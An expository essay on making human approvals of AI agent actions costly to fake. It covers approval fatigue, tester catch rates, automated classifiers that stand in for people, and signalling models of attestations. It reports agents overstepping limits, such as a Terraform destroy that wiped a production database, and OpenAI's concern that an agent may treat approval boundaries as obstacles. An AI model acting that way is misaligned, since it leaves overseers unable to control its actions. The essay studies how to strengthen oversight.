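# Designing human approvals of AI actions that are costly to fake

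## What an approval is supposed to tell other people

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing files, running commands, sending messages or spending money, and chooses each step based on the last one. Some steps can do irreversible damage, so most agent products can pause before a step and ask a person to allow it, which engineers call having a human in the loop. The person's answer goes into a record that people who were not there may later rely on. But the record of an approval looks the same whether the person studied the action or clicked without reading.

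Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a billing page. The agent proposes a command that would change the structure of a table in the production database, which holds live customer accounts. A prompt shows the text of the command and a few options, the developer chooses "Yes", and the command runs. Two weeks later some accounts turn out to be wrong, and the developer's manager opens the log to find out how the change got through. This case is invented, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account of its coding agent, lists attempted migrations (changes of this kind) against a production database among its real incidents.

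The developer is the overseer, the person who approves or rejects the system's proposed actions. The manager is a relying party, someone who depends on the approval without having watched the developer give it. A customer, a regulator or a court could also be a relying party.

The agent has more information than anyone else involved: the original request, the files it has opened, and the output of every earlier command. The overseer may have followed little of that and often decides from the approval prompt alone, which can be a poor guide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of reports of agents damaging users' files, points out that approval prompts show commands but not what the commands will do to the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but whoever approves it authorises whatever code the script contains.

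The manager sees even less. According to Anthropic's documentation, the log a company exports from Claude Code lists each permission decision with the time, a user identifier, the kind of tool, the word "accept" or "reject", and a source. For a shell command, the source "user_temporary" means that a person chose "Yes" for this one occasion, while "config" usually means that a rule or setting allowed the action without anyone answering a prompt. The text of the command appears only if the company has switched on detailed logging. A trace that is off by default also records how long the prompt waited for an answer, but a long wait can also mean that the developer was away, and no field records whether anyone read the prompt.

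### The three jobs of an approval

The developer's click authorises the command to run and assigns responsibility, so the company knows whose decision it was. It also serves as evidence that somebody looked at the command first and found no reason to stop it.

People also dispute authorisation, mostly over which actions an approval covers. Anthropic uses an automated checker that can approve actions in place of a human. In most of the misses that its engineers examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change but had not said that the agent was allowed to overwrite the change's history. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier in the session, and the checker treated that as permission for the new action.

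A person can become responsible for an AI agent's action with very little formality. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, an online community that teaches data engineering, describes moving a website to Amazon's cloud in February 2026 with Claude Code doing much of the work. He used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure according to a "state file" listing what exists. The agent had been deleting some duplicate resources one at a time. It then suggested a cleaner way, Terraform's destroy command, which deletes everything listed in the state file. To Grigorev this "looked logical". But the agent had unpacked an archive from his old computer and replaced the state file with one that listed the live course platform. The command deleted the platform, its database and the visible backups, including two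 and a half years of students' work. Amazon took a day to restore them.

Grigorev writes that the incident was his own fault. *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Rootly's interview with him, adds that he was running the agent in a mode that skips permission prompts, so there was no formal approval to click. He saw the proposal, thought it made sense and did not stop it. He still holds himself answerable and declines to blame the agent.

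Of the jobs an approval has, a bare click does worst at providing evidence. *Who Approved This?* (2026) looks at how people at a financial technology startup approve code written by agents. One reviewer there has other agents read the change, run the tests and draft a review, then checks the agents' findings against real data and decides whether to post the review under their own name. Of all this, "the platform records only the approval". The software that guards the codebase also counts a conditional approval as an approval. The study had only two respondents, so it cannot establish how common any of this is, but it does show how much of a careful reviewer's judgment can be invisible to the people who later rely on the approval.

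Clicking "approve" authorises an action and makes the person who clicked responsible for it, but whether they examined the action depends on what they did before clicking. A developer who clicks without reading has authorised the command as fully as one who spent an hour on it, and is just as answerable. A company's approval system can therefore work well for granting permission and assigning blame while giving nobody any assurance about the actions themselves.

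Review means examining the proposed action closely enough that a fault could change the decision. Ratification means approving without such an examination. A review can end in approval, and most reviews of sound actions should. The time taken doesn't determine whether a review happened, because someone who knows the database well may review a short command in four seconds, while a distracted person can look at the same command for ten minutes and ratify it. An attestation is anything the overseer supplies, beyond the approval itself, as evidence of review. An example is a note of what the developer checked before approving, though a developer who checked nothing could write the same note.

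### Whether the person looked, and what kind of person looked

Economists have studied this sort of problem for decades, in settings where one person acts on another's behalf and knows more than the other does. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, sorts the cases into hidden action and hidden information. (Economists call the person who acts the "agent" and the person who depends on them the "principal". In an approval those are the overseer and the relying party, and the AI agent is neither.)

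With a hidden action, the principal cannot observe what the other person does. The usual example is effort, and Arrow calls the relation between physician and patient a notorious case. The patient goes to the physician for knowledge that the patient lacks, and so cannot check whether the physician was as diligent as possible. Arrow adds that the action must influence the outcome without completely determining it, because otherwise the principal could infer the action from the outcome.

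Approvals of AI actions meet that condition very well. If most of what an agent proposes is sound, an overseer who approves everything will get good outcomes most of the time, as a diligent one would. A diligent overseer will also sometimes approve a command that goes wrong. So the manager with the damaged accounts cannot infer from the damage that the developer failed to check the command, and a manager who sees no damage has even less evidence of whether the developer checked.

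Hidden information covers cases where one side knows something relevant that the other does not. Arrow's examples include insurance, where buyers often know better than the insurer how likely they are to make a claim. Economists call a lasting fact like this about the buyer a type. The relying party faces a hidden type too, because it cannot see whether the overseer is generally careful or able to recognise a bad database command.

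Evidence about a developer's type may be of little use for judging what they did in a particular case, and vice versa. A good record over a year is evidence about type. It makes it more likely that the developer read Friday afternoon's prompt, but doesn't show that they did. Proof that they read it doesn't show whether they understood it.

That last gap is between engagement, which is whether the overseer made a real attempt to examine the action, and competence, which is whether an attempt by this person could find the fault. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework written by researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields. They list motivation separately from knowledge and skills among the human factors in oversight. They also hold that overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that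 something is wrong and have enough control to do something about it. When a badly designed process denies them that control, they are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

An engaged overseer who lacks competence still reviews, in the sense used here, because some fault of a kind they know would have changed their answer. But the action may have a fault they wouldn't recognize, and a relying party who hears "a person reviewed this" may well assume they would.

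Grigorev's case is hard to classify. He knows Terraform well enough to teach it, and he considered the proposal and had a reason for accepting it. But he did not know that the state file had changed, and he did not go through the list of what the command would delete, which would have revealed it. His failure was partly weak engagement and partly missing information, and the remedy depends on which of these is the problem. Better incentives may help with an overseer who does not look, and training may help with one who looks and does not understand. Neither does much for an overseer whose screen omits the decisive fact.

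### What people approve in current products

Approval steps in agent products now come in roughly three kinds, and a yes covers a different amount in each.

The oldest kind of approval is the prompt for each action. Anthropic's documentation says that in Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. OpenAI describes a comparable policy for its coding agent Codex, under which it asks before running any command outside a trusted set. Even with these prompts, one click can approve more than one action. Claude Code users can say yes and also tell it not to ask again about similar commands, and Codex users can approve a type of action for the rest of a session.

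Plan approval moves the decision earlier. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads the files, writes out what it intends to do and waits. The person can send it back to keep planning, approve the plan and then check each edit by hand, or approve the plan and let an automated check handle the actions that follow. They can also edit the plan in a text editor. A plan is easier to think about than a stream of commands, but someone who chooses the automated option is approving many commands that the agent has not yet written.

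The newest arrangement brings in a person only for exceptions. When OpenAI runs Codex on its own staff's machines, it wants low-risk actions to go ahead and higher-risk ones to stop for review (OpenAI, 2026). Codex works inside a sandbox, which limits where it can write and what it can reach, and it asks for approval when it needs to go outside. The request goes to the user by default, or to a separate AI agent if a feature called Auto-review is on. OpenAI says it uses a separate agent because the main agent's job is to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle.

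In the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, too, a second model, a classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Auto mode has been the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor since the autumn of 2026. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic's reason was approval fatigue, the tendency of people who see many prompts to stop paying attention to them. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) cites approval rates so high that many users are probably clicking by reflex.

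Human checks on work that agents have already done are also thin inside the AI companies. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which draws on the companies' voluntary reporting, automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them.

### Why anyone still wants a person's approval

Organisations have several reasons to keep human approval even if an automated check can do the job. The person who gave the instruction knows what they meant by it, while a classifier has to infer it and, by Anthropic's account, fails most often at that step. A person, unlike a classifier, can answer for a decision to an employer or a customer. Some laws require human oversight, including the EU's AI Act for high-risk systems. And when one AI system checks another, it may miss problems that both are prone to miss. *Who Approved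 This?* warns that a human reviewer who only validates an agent's findings may also inherit its blind spots.

The companies that are removing routine prompts still rely on human judgement where mistakes would be serious. Anthropic, for example, still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its engineers write that auto mode is a substantial improvement for someone who had been skipping all permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who had been approving every action with care.

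The case for human approval therefore depends on the approver being careful. An employer who pays for human approval, or a customer who is reassured by it, assumes the approver would have rejected a bad command. But the log entry looks the same if the approver was just hurrying through prompts. This matters more as routine approvals disappear, because the requests that still reach people are increasingly the ones where a mistake would do the most harm.

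An organisation that wants to know which kind of approval it has must ask for something more than the click, or arrange a test that the overseer can pass only by looking. There are six main candidates:

- The overseer records a prediction, such as what the command will change or how likely it is to be faulty, before seeing the answer.
- The overseer writes down an objection to the action, or the reasons for allowing it.
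- The organisation slips planted errors, meaning faults it already knows about, in among the real requests and watches whether the overseer rejects them.
- The overseer signs off with something at stake, such as money, a professional licence or a reputation, and stands to lose it if the action proves faulty.
- Several people judge the same action without conferring, and the organisation compares their answers.
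- The system keeps a record of the review itself, including what the overseer opened, how long they spent on it and what they checked.

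## How little a bare approval reveals

Each of these additions takes up the overseer's time, so an organisation should want one only if the bare approval is not already good evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how differently people respond to safe and dangerous actions. If overseers approved nearly every safe action and rejected nearly every dangerous one, a log full of approvals would be reassuring by itself, and the manager in the billing example would have little reason to ask whether the developer had read the prompt.

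### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

In everyday use, nobody knows which of an agent's proposals were dangerous, so nobody can count how many dangerous ones people approved. Anthropic avoided this problem in a study it published in August 2026, when it was making its automated check the default in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study, in which they worked with the agent in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command could run, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour.

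Only 143 testers rejected the command, a catch rate (the share of faulty actions that an overseer rejects) of 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about one in twenty, so 110 got past both. Willison (2026), a software developer who comments on AI tools, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour, but points out that the check still let 11% of the commands through.

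Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so the two figures come from different people, and some testers may have reached their fiftieth prompt because they were clicking fast. Fatigue is still the most natural explanation for a drop that large, since a person's ability to recognise a dangerous command should not change much within a session.

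The study has other limits. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and a developer with live customer accounts at stake might look harder. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which supported a product change it was making.

Because each tester received only one planted command, the 13.6% could mean either that about one tester in seven reads every prompt or that every tester reads about one prompt in seven. Knowing who gave an approval would help a relying party a great deal in the first case, but not at all in the second. Anthropic also didn't report why testers approved the command. Some may never have read it, and others may have read it and seen nothing wrong. The study used a single surprise to measure what people did without a standing reason to look. An organisation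 could give overseers such a reason by planting errors regularly.

### What an approval does to the odds

Anthropic also published figures from real use, in which Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. The higher rejection rate doesn't prove that they read plans more closely, because a plan gives people more to disagree with, and a user who rejects one may just prefer a different approach. The 97% also covers only the prompts that users have left switched on. About 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

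Two calculations illustrate how much evidence an approval provides. They are not estimates, because they combine data from real users and paid testers and use invented numbers where data is missing.

Suppose that an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 1% are dangerous. Overseers approve 97% of all the actions, as real users do, and 86.4% of the dangerous ones, as the testers did. Rounded to whole actions, the results are:

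| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 86 | 14 | 100 |
| Safe | 9,614 | 286 | 9,900 |
| Total | 9,700 | 300 | 10,000 |

Before anyone answers the prompt, the chance that an action is dangerous is 1%. Among approved actions it is 86.4 in 9,700, or about 0.89%. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence:

P(dangerous | approved) = P(approved | dangerous) × P(dangerous) / P(approved) = 0.864 × 0.01 / 0.97 ≈ 0.0089

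The approval lowers the chance that the action is dangerous by about 11% in relative terms. The relative reduction would be the same if the starting chance were 0.1% or 2%, as long as people still approved 97% of actions overall. If people caught 89% of dangerous actions and the overall approval rate stayed the same, approval would lower the original starting chance to about 0.11%. Rejections are more informative here. About 4.5% of rejected actions are dangerous, more than four times the starting figure, but there are very few rejections to learn from.

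The second calculation estimates the probability that the overseer reviewed the action at all. Suppose that half of all overseers review requests and approve 96% of them, while the other half ratify every request without review. If each group receives 100 requests, the reviewers give 96 approvals and the ratifiers give 100, so a randomly chosen approval has a 96 in 196 chance, or about 49%, of coming from a reviewer. The approval slightly lowers the probability of review from its initial 50%, because only reviewers ever reject requests.

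A long run of approvals would be stronger evidence. If one overseer approved 50 actions in a row, and each answer was independent, the chance that they were a reviewer would fall to about 11%. But the relying party can draw this conclusion only if it knows that 4% of the actions deserved to be rejected. If the agent had proposed only good actions, a diligent reviewer would also have approved all 50.

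For the same reason, the 97% approval rate alone doesn't show whether people review actions carefully. They may approve nearly everything because nearly everything is fine. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and in the first calculation a perfect overseer would approve 99% of actions, which is more than real users approve. A 97% rate could come from careful people whose agent gets 3% of its proposals wrong, or from people who reject 3% of prompts at random. The tester study is more informative because the researchers knew that the command in each test was bad.

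Approvals can also be more informative than these calculations suggest. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. In one version of the experiment, 34 people had to allow or deny each of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. They blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. Overreach therefore made up 39% of the proposed actions but about 21% of the approved ones.

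However, the conditions were much easier for the overseer. The prompts described each action in plain words, the whole study took about eleven minutes, and more than a third of the proposals were bad. A developer supervising a coding agent faces long sessions and cryptic commands, and faults are rare. The two studies also measured different things, since people may welcome an unrequested action (30 of the 34 people allowed the assistant to call the airport) but hardly ever welcome a destructive command. Still, Yan's results suggest that the value of an approval depends heavily on how the prompts are written and how often something is wrong.

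A manager who knows the developer behind a bare approval may still be unable to tell how closely the developer looked at the action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence from a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% said they often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. Among the other developers it was 67%, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who did not, at 70% against 43%. That gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents.

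A reputation for careful code review is a poor guide to how someone answers permission prompts. However, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line comparisons of old and new code) were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production settings without close review.

Developers give a more favorable picture when asked directly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate their diligence, so the true share of careful readers is likely lower.

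### Why attention wears out

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing an agent damages the abilities needed to oversee it. The position paper draws on decades of research into automation and describes damage on two timescales.

Within a session, the problem is mostly fatigue. The overseer is usually the user, who wants to finish a task but is also supposed to follow the agent's plan, judge each step and foresee what might go wrong. The agent produces material faster than anyone can read it. Most prompts turn out to be harmless, so people fall back on quick, habitual judgment and do not easily switch to slow, analytical thinking when a bad command appears.

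An approval prompt makes this worse because it always shows the agent's decision first. This encourages anchoring, people's tendency to settle near the first answer they see. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people agree with an AI system's decision more often if they see it before forming their own. The prompt also encourages automation bias, in which people accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong.

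Over months or years, people may lose the skill to judge an agent's actions. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less able they are to step in when it fails. A developer who has let an agent write every database change for two years may no longer recognise a bad one. A break can restore a tired overseer's attention, but it won't give them knowledge they have lost, or never gained because they have always worked with agents.

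Mitchell and colleagues add that poor approvals may make later ones worse. Developers often train AI systems on people's approvals. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, training on those approvals could produce agents whose proposals are easier to approve without thought.

One objection they answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions partway through a running plan, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust to them. Another objection is that clearer explanations and fuller logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but point out that an explanation helps only someone who still has the attention and skill to use it, that it can also increase misplaced trust, and that no interface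 prevents the fatigue of a long session.

The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this reliability, that regulations require oversight now, and that training on people's preferences cannot produce it alone if people prefer agreeable answers to accurate ones. This is their least complete reply, because a company could drop routine human approval once an automated check performs better than the human, even if the agent is still imperfect.

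The evidence is stronger for fatigue than for lost skill. The drop from 17% to 5% in the tester study is what fatigue would produce. For lost skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on research into other kinds of automation and other uses of AI, such as essay writing. That research makes lost skill plausible among people who oversee agents, but it does not show how large the loss is or how quickly it sets in.

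### People who look and still miss the error

Inattention is only part of the problem, so an organisation needs more than proof that the overseer looked. Several studies from 2026 observed or interviewed people who did look, and those people still missed a great deal.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that broke a stated requirement but passed the automatic checks. The programmers could reread the requirements, inspect and run the code, and question the agent, and the instructions had warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality. They found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases.

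In 34 of the 43 cases where programmers missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was nearly as high when they missed the defect as when they fixed it. Even a sincere assurance from an overseer is therefore weak evidence that the work is sound. Time spent was a better guide. Programmers averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

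Skill also mattered, with beginners resolving 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which is evidence against the idea that people will adapt simply by using them. But the programmers improved from 28% in the first round of tasks to 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them how their earlier solutions turned out. Such feedback may help people adapt, but people who approve agents' actions at work seldom get it so promptly.

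Programmers may also stay vigilant only briefly after a visible failure. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The samples are small and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found similar failures outside programming. They ran three studies of an agent that browses the web and displays a trace, a running account of its steps. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company. One task in the first study was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of twelve completed attempts, ten gave a wrong answer. The most common fault, which occurred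 six times, was that the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the correct figure.

In the second study, participants only judged whether finished answers were correct. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. But an agent can carry out a step badly even when the sequence of steps is sensible, and a summary of the sequence may hide the mistake. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the process, and 65% when shown a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed, although the tasks were not the same for both displays.

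The third study tested directly whether better tools would help. The researchers built an interface around the checklist, with links from each item to its evidence, and compared it with the ordinary trace. People found errors faster with the new interface, but their overall accuracy barely changed, at 77.1% compared with 72.9% for the trace. Their average confidence when they wrongly accepted a bad answer was also higher with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The study had only twelve participants, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement in accuracy. Still, the higher confidence suggests that a tool can make a review feel more thorough without making it more accurate.

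Experienced developers know they cannot check everything, so they rely on shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and identified four shortcuts. Developers assume the agent followed its plan, take passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct, skim the agent's output and explanations for anything odd, and trust the agent when they are working with something unfamiliar. The interviews date from July and August 2025, and 12 of the developers worked for one company, so the list may not be complete or typical.

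Each shortcut saves a lot of time but misses a predictable kind of problem. Running the tests would not have revealed any of the silent defects in the programming experiment, because the researchers had designed the defects to pass the tests. The reliance on plans also makes users' 39% rejection rate for plans less reassuring, because a developer may argue carefully over a plan and then never check whether the agent followed it.

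Even a skilled overseer can judge only what the approval prompt shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports, and in 31 of them the prompt did not show enough for an informed decision.

One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had released a feature written in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier. The developer said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," but admitted to being no judge of Go.

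## When an attestation separates review from ratification

The developer who read every line of code in an unfamiliar language would have clicked the same button as a colleague who read none of it. A company can ask both of them for more, such as a longer form or an answer to a harder question, but this helps tell them apart only if they would respond differently. Economists studying job applicants and insurance customers worked out when people respond differently to such requests. Their results apply to approvals with one change, because an overseer chooses whether to review, whereas an applicant's ability is fixed.

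### Signals, menus and free messages

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considers an employer who can see an applicant's education but not their future productivity. Education is a signal, an observable act from which others infer something they cannot see. In Spence's numerical example, education does not raise anyone's productivity. Some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. An amount of education y costs the first group y and the second group y/2, counting effort as well as money.

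Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a required amount of education, y*, and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant gets 2 − y* with the education and 1 without it, so they skip it if y* is above 1. Education costs a more productive applicant half as much, so they get 2 − y*/2 with it and acquire it if y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore leads only the more productive applicants to get the education, which economists call a separating outcome. A requirement of 1.9 sorts people no better than one of 1.1, and it costs the productive applicants more.

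The same model has pooling outcomes, in which everyone acts identically. If the groups are equal in size, the employer could pay the average value, 1.5, to anyone who meets a requirement of 0.4, and 1 to anyone who does not. Everyone then meets the requirement, so the employer learns nothing from it. No applicant gains by skipping it, because they would lose 0.5 in pay and save at most 0.4. Spence calls such requirements "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information", and they can persist even if education costs everyone the same. Many approval forms may be like this, with everyone filling them in because the system rejects blank ones.

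Separation requires a difference in cost, but that difference does not guarantee it. If applicants could buy only one or three units of education, one unit would not deter the less productive group, and three would cost the productive group more than it gained. An attestation can also be too easy or too hard to separate review from ratification, even if reviewing makes it easier to produce.

Spence's applicants move first, whereas in screening the uninformed side does, setting terms or tests so that people reveal what they are by how they respond. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, study insurers who cannot tell accident-prone customers from safe ones. The insurers can offer full cover at a high rate and partial cover at a low rate. Accident-prone customers choose full cover, while safe customers choose partial cover because they expect few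 accidents. But the partial policy has to cover little enough to deter accident-prone customers, so safe customers cannot get full cover at a rate that would be fair to them, and their loss does not benefit the accident-prone.

A message that costs nothing to send can also carry information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such messages, which economists call cheap talk, can be more informative when the sender and receiver want more similar things. Suppose a developer knows how risky a command is, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely. The manager wants the level of precaution to match the risk, and the developer, who finds precautions tedious, wants it 0.1 lower. If the manager believed exact figures, the developer would understate them. In the standard version of the model, set out in *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT (Wolitzky,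 2024), this developer can credibly convey only whether the risk is above or below 0.7. If the developer wanted the level 0.25 lower, no message would be credible.

A free message is even less useful for showing that a review took place. A developer wants the manager to believe they reviewed the command whether or not they did. Wolitzky points out that cheap talk cannot be informative when the receiver has two possible responses and the sender always wants the same one. A bare click, taken as a claim to have reviewed the command, is a message of this kind.

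Repeated dealings can help keep approvals honest. *Cheap talk when interests conflict* describes a model in which low-cost signals survive a conflict of interest as long as the same individuals keep interacting. A developer and a manager may work together for years, but the developer can build a reputation for honest approvals only if the manager sometimes finds out which approvals were honest. A customer or a court may deal with the overseer only once, in which case no such reputation can form between them.

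### Why an honest signal can be cheap

Research on animal signals suggests that approval need not be laborious to be credible. *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) showed that honest signals can place almost no burden on the signaler, provided that false ones would place a heavy one. In its simplest example, an animal can signal any quality up to its true one without harm but dies if it signals more, so every animal signals truthfully and none is harmed. Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle, by contrast, holds that a peacock's tail is a believable sign of quality because it is a burden to grow and carry.

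Lachmann and colleagues contrast the peacock with the male sparrow, whose black bib indicates how well he fights. The bib takes very little energy to grow, but it stays honest because other sparrows can test it by starting a fight, and they punish bluffers. A peahen choosing a mate cannot test his genetic quality, which shows only later, in his offspring, so his tail has to be a burden to him. Signals that take little energy to produce can therefore work where the receiver can verify the claim. But when the receivers impose the penalty, their mistakes hurt honest signallers too, as when sparrows misread each other's bibs and fight for no reason.

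In *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (2023), Számadó, Zachar and colleagues later proved the point for a much wider class of models, including some in which honest signallers profit from the signal itself. In *The application of animal signaling theory to human phenomena*, the anthropologist Cronk similarly writes that not every cost keeps a signal honest, and refers to "hard-to-fake" signals.

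People in a laboratory behave roughly as this theory predicts. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, had 196 students in Budapest play a game in which a sender of high or low quality chose one of two symbols. A receiver who saw only the symbol then decided whether to give the sender a prize worth 1,200 forints. All senders wanted the prize, but receivers gained only by giving it to high-quality senders and refusing it to low-quality ones.

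When the two symbols cost the same, 49% of senders' choices were honest, about what chance would produce. When one symbol cost 1,500 forints more than the other for everyone, 56% were honest. When it cost 1,500 more for low-quality senders but only 200 more for high-quality ones, 71% were honest. The amount that honest senders paid made no significant difference. Even in the most favourable condition, receivers made the right decision only 58% of the time. A designer of approvals can expect a difference in costs to make attestations more honest, but not to separate review from ratification cleanly.

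### The review condition

Spence's applicants cannot choose how productive they are, but a developer can choose whether to review each command or merely ratify it. Pei's *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2015) extends the cheap-talk model to senders who must first acquire their information, usually at a cost, as a doctor does when diagnosing a patient. Stephenson's *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design* (2011) is a law review article on how to get officials to research their decisions. In its model, an official does more research if the expected payoff after doing so (the "research payoff") exceeds the expected payoff without it (the "default payoff") by more than the research costs.

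The same comparison works for an overseer who has to supply an attestation with each approval. It needs these quantities:

- f is the chance that the relying party checks the approval.
- s is the chance of passing the check after a review, and π is the chance of passing without one.
- V is the difference to the overseer between passing and failing, such as a lost bonus.
- k is the cost of reviewing, which is mostly time.
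- a_R is the cost of producing the attestation after a review, and a_N is the cost of producing it without one.

The overseer loses V only if the relying party checks and the overseer fails. Someone who reviews therefore expects to lose f(1 − s)V through failed checks and spends k + a_R on the work. Someone who ratifies expects to lose f(1 − π)V and spends a_N. Reviewing is at least as good for the overseer when

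k + a_R + f(1 − s)V ≤ a_N + f(1 − π)V

which rearranges to the review condition:

f(s − π)V ≥ k + a_R − a_N

The left side is what the overseer gains at the check by having reviewed, and the right side is the extra effort that reviewing takes. An attestation has to be harder for the same person to produce, or fail the check more often, when they have not reviewed. This differs from Spence's signal, which had to be harder for one kind of person to produce than for another.

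If the condition holds, a relying party who knows the terms can infer review from the attestation, because faking it would leave the overseer worse off than reviewing. This inference holds even if the check is weak evidence in any single case. Suppose reviewers pass 95% of checks, ratifiers pass 60%, and overseers review half of all actions. A pass then raises the probability of review only from 50% to 61%. But if V is large enough, the same check makes ratifying a worse choice than reviewing, and overseers who respond to the incentive will review nearly everything.

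An overseer can also fake an attestation in several ways, such as guessing, asking a colleague, or having a language model write it. These methods differ in effort and in their chance of passing, so the condition has to hold against whichever works best for the overseer. A designer who considers only the easiest method will overrate the attestation.

### What the condition rules out

The table applies the condition to five invented attestations. In each case a review takes $10 worth of the overseer's time, and the relying party checks one approval in ten.

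| Attestation | s | π | a_R | a_N | Smallest V that makes review pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare click | 100% | 100% | $0 | $0 | No amount is enough |
| Long form that anyone can complete | 100% | 100% | $10 | $10 | No amount is enough |
| Question about the action, easy to guess | 95% | 60% | $1 | $1 | $286 |
| Question about the action, hard to guess | 95% | 10% | $1 | $1 | $118 |
| Easy question, but with supporting details that are slow to invent | 95% | 60% | $1 | $8 | $86 |

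A check on a bare click can confirm only that somebody clicked, so people pass equally often whether or not they reviewed. The left side of the condition is then zero whatever V is, while the right side is k. A company that threatens to dismiss careless approvers but checks only their clicks gives them no reason to read anything. Punishing people when an action they approved goes wrong does favour reviewers, because it depends on the outcome rather than the click, but only slightly if faults are rare.

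A long form adds the same amount to a_R and a_N, so the two increases cancel. A forced delay before the "approve" button becomes active usually cancels in the same way. It could help a little if overseers have nothing else to do while they wait, such as using a phone or a second window, because reading the command would then take almost no extra time and k would fall. Requiring a written explanation can make matters worse. If a ratifier has a language model produce the text in seconds while a reviewer writes it by hand, a_R exceeds a_N, and the requirement burdens the reviewer more than the ratifier.

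A good attestation is a by-product of review. A developer who has traced what a migration will do to the billing table knows which column it removes and which programs read that column, and can write both down in a few seconds. Someone who has not traced it would have to do most of the review to find out. In principle, attesting without a review (a_N) could take more effort than reviewing and then attesting (k + a_R), so reviewing would be worthwhile even without the threat of a check. In practice, this requires a person or program that can recognise a wrong answer, because otherwise the easiest way to fake the attestation is to type anything at all.

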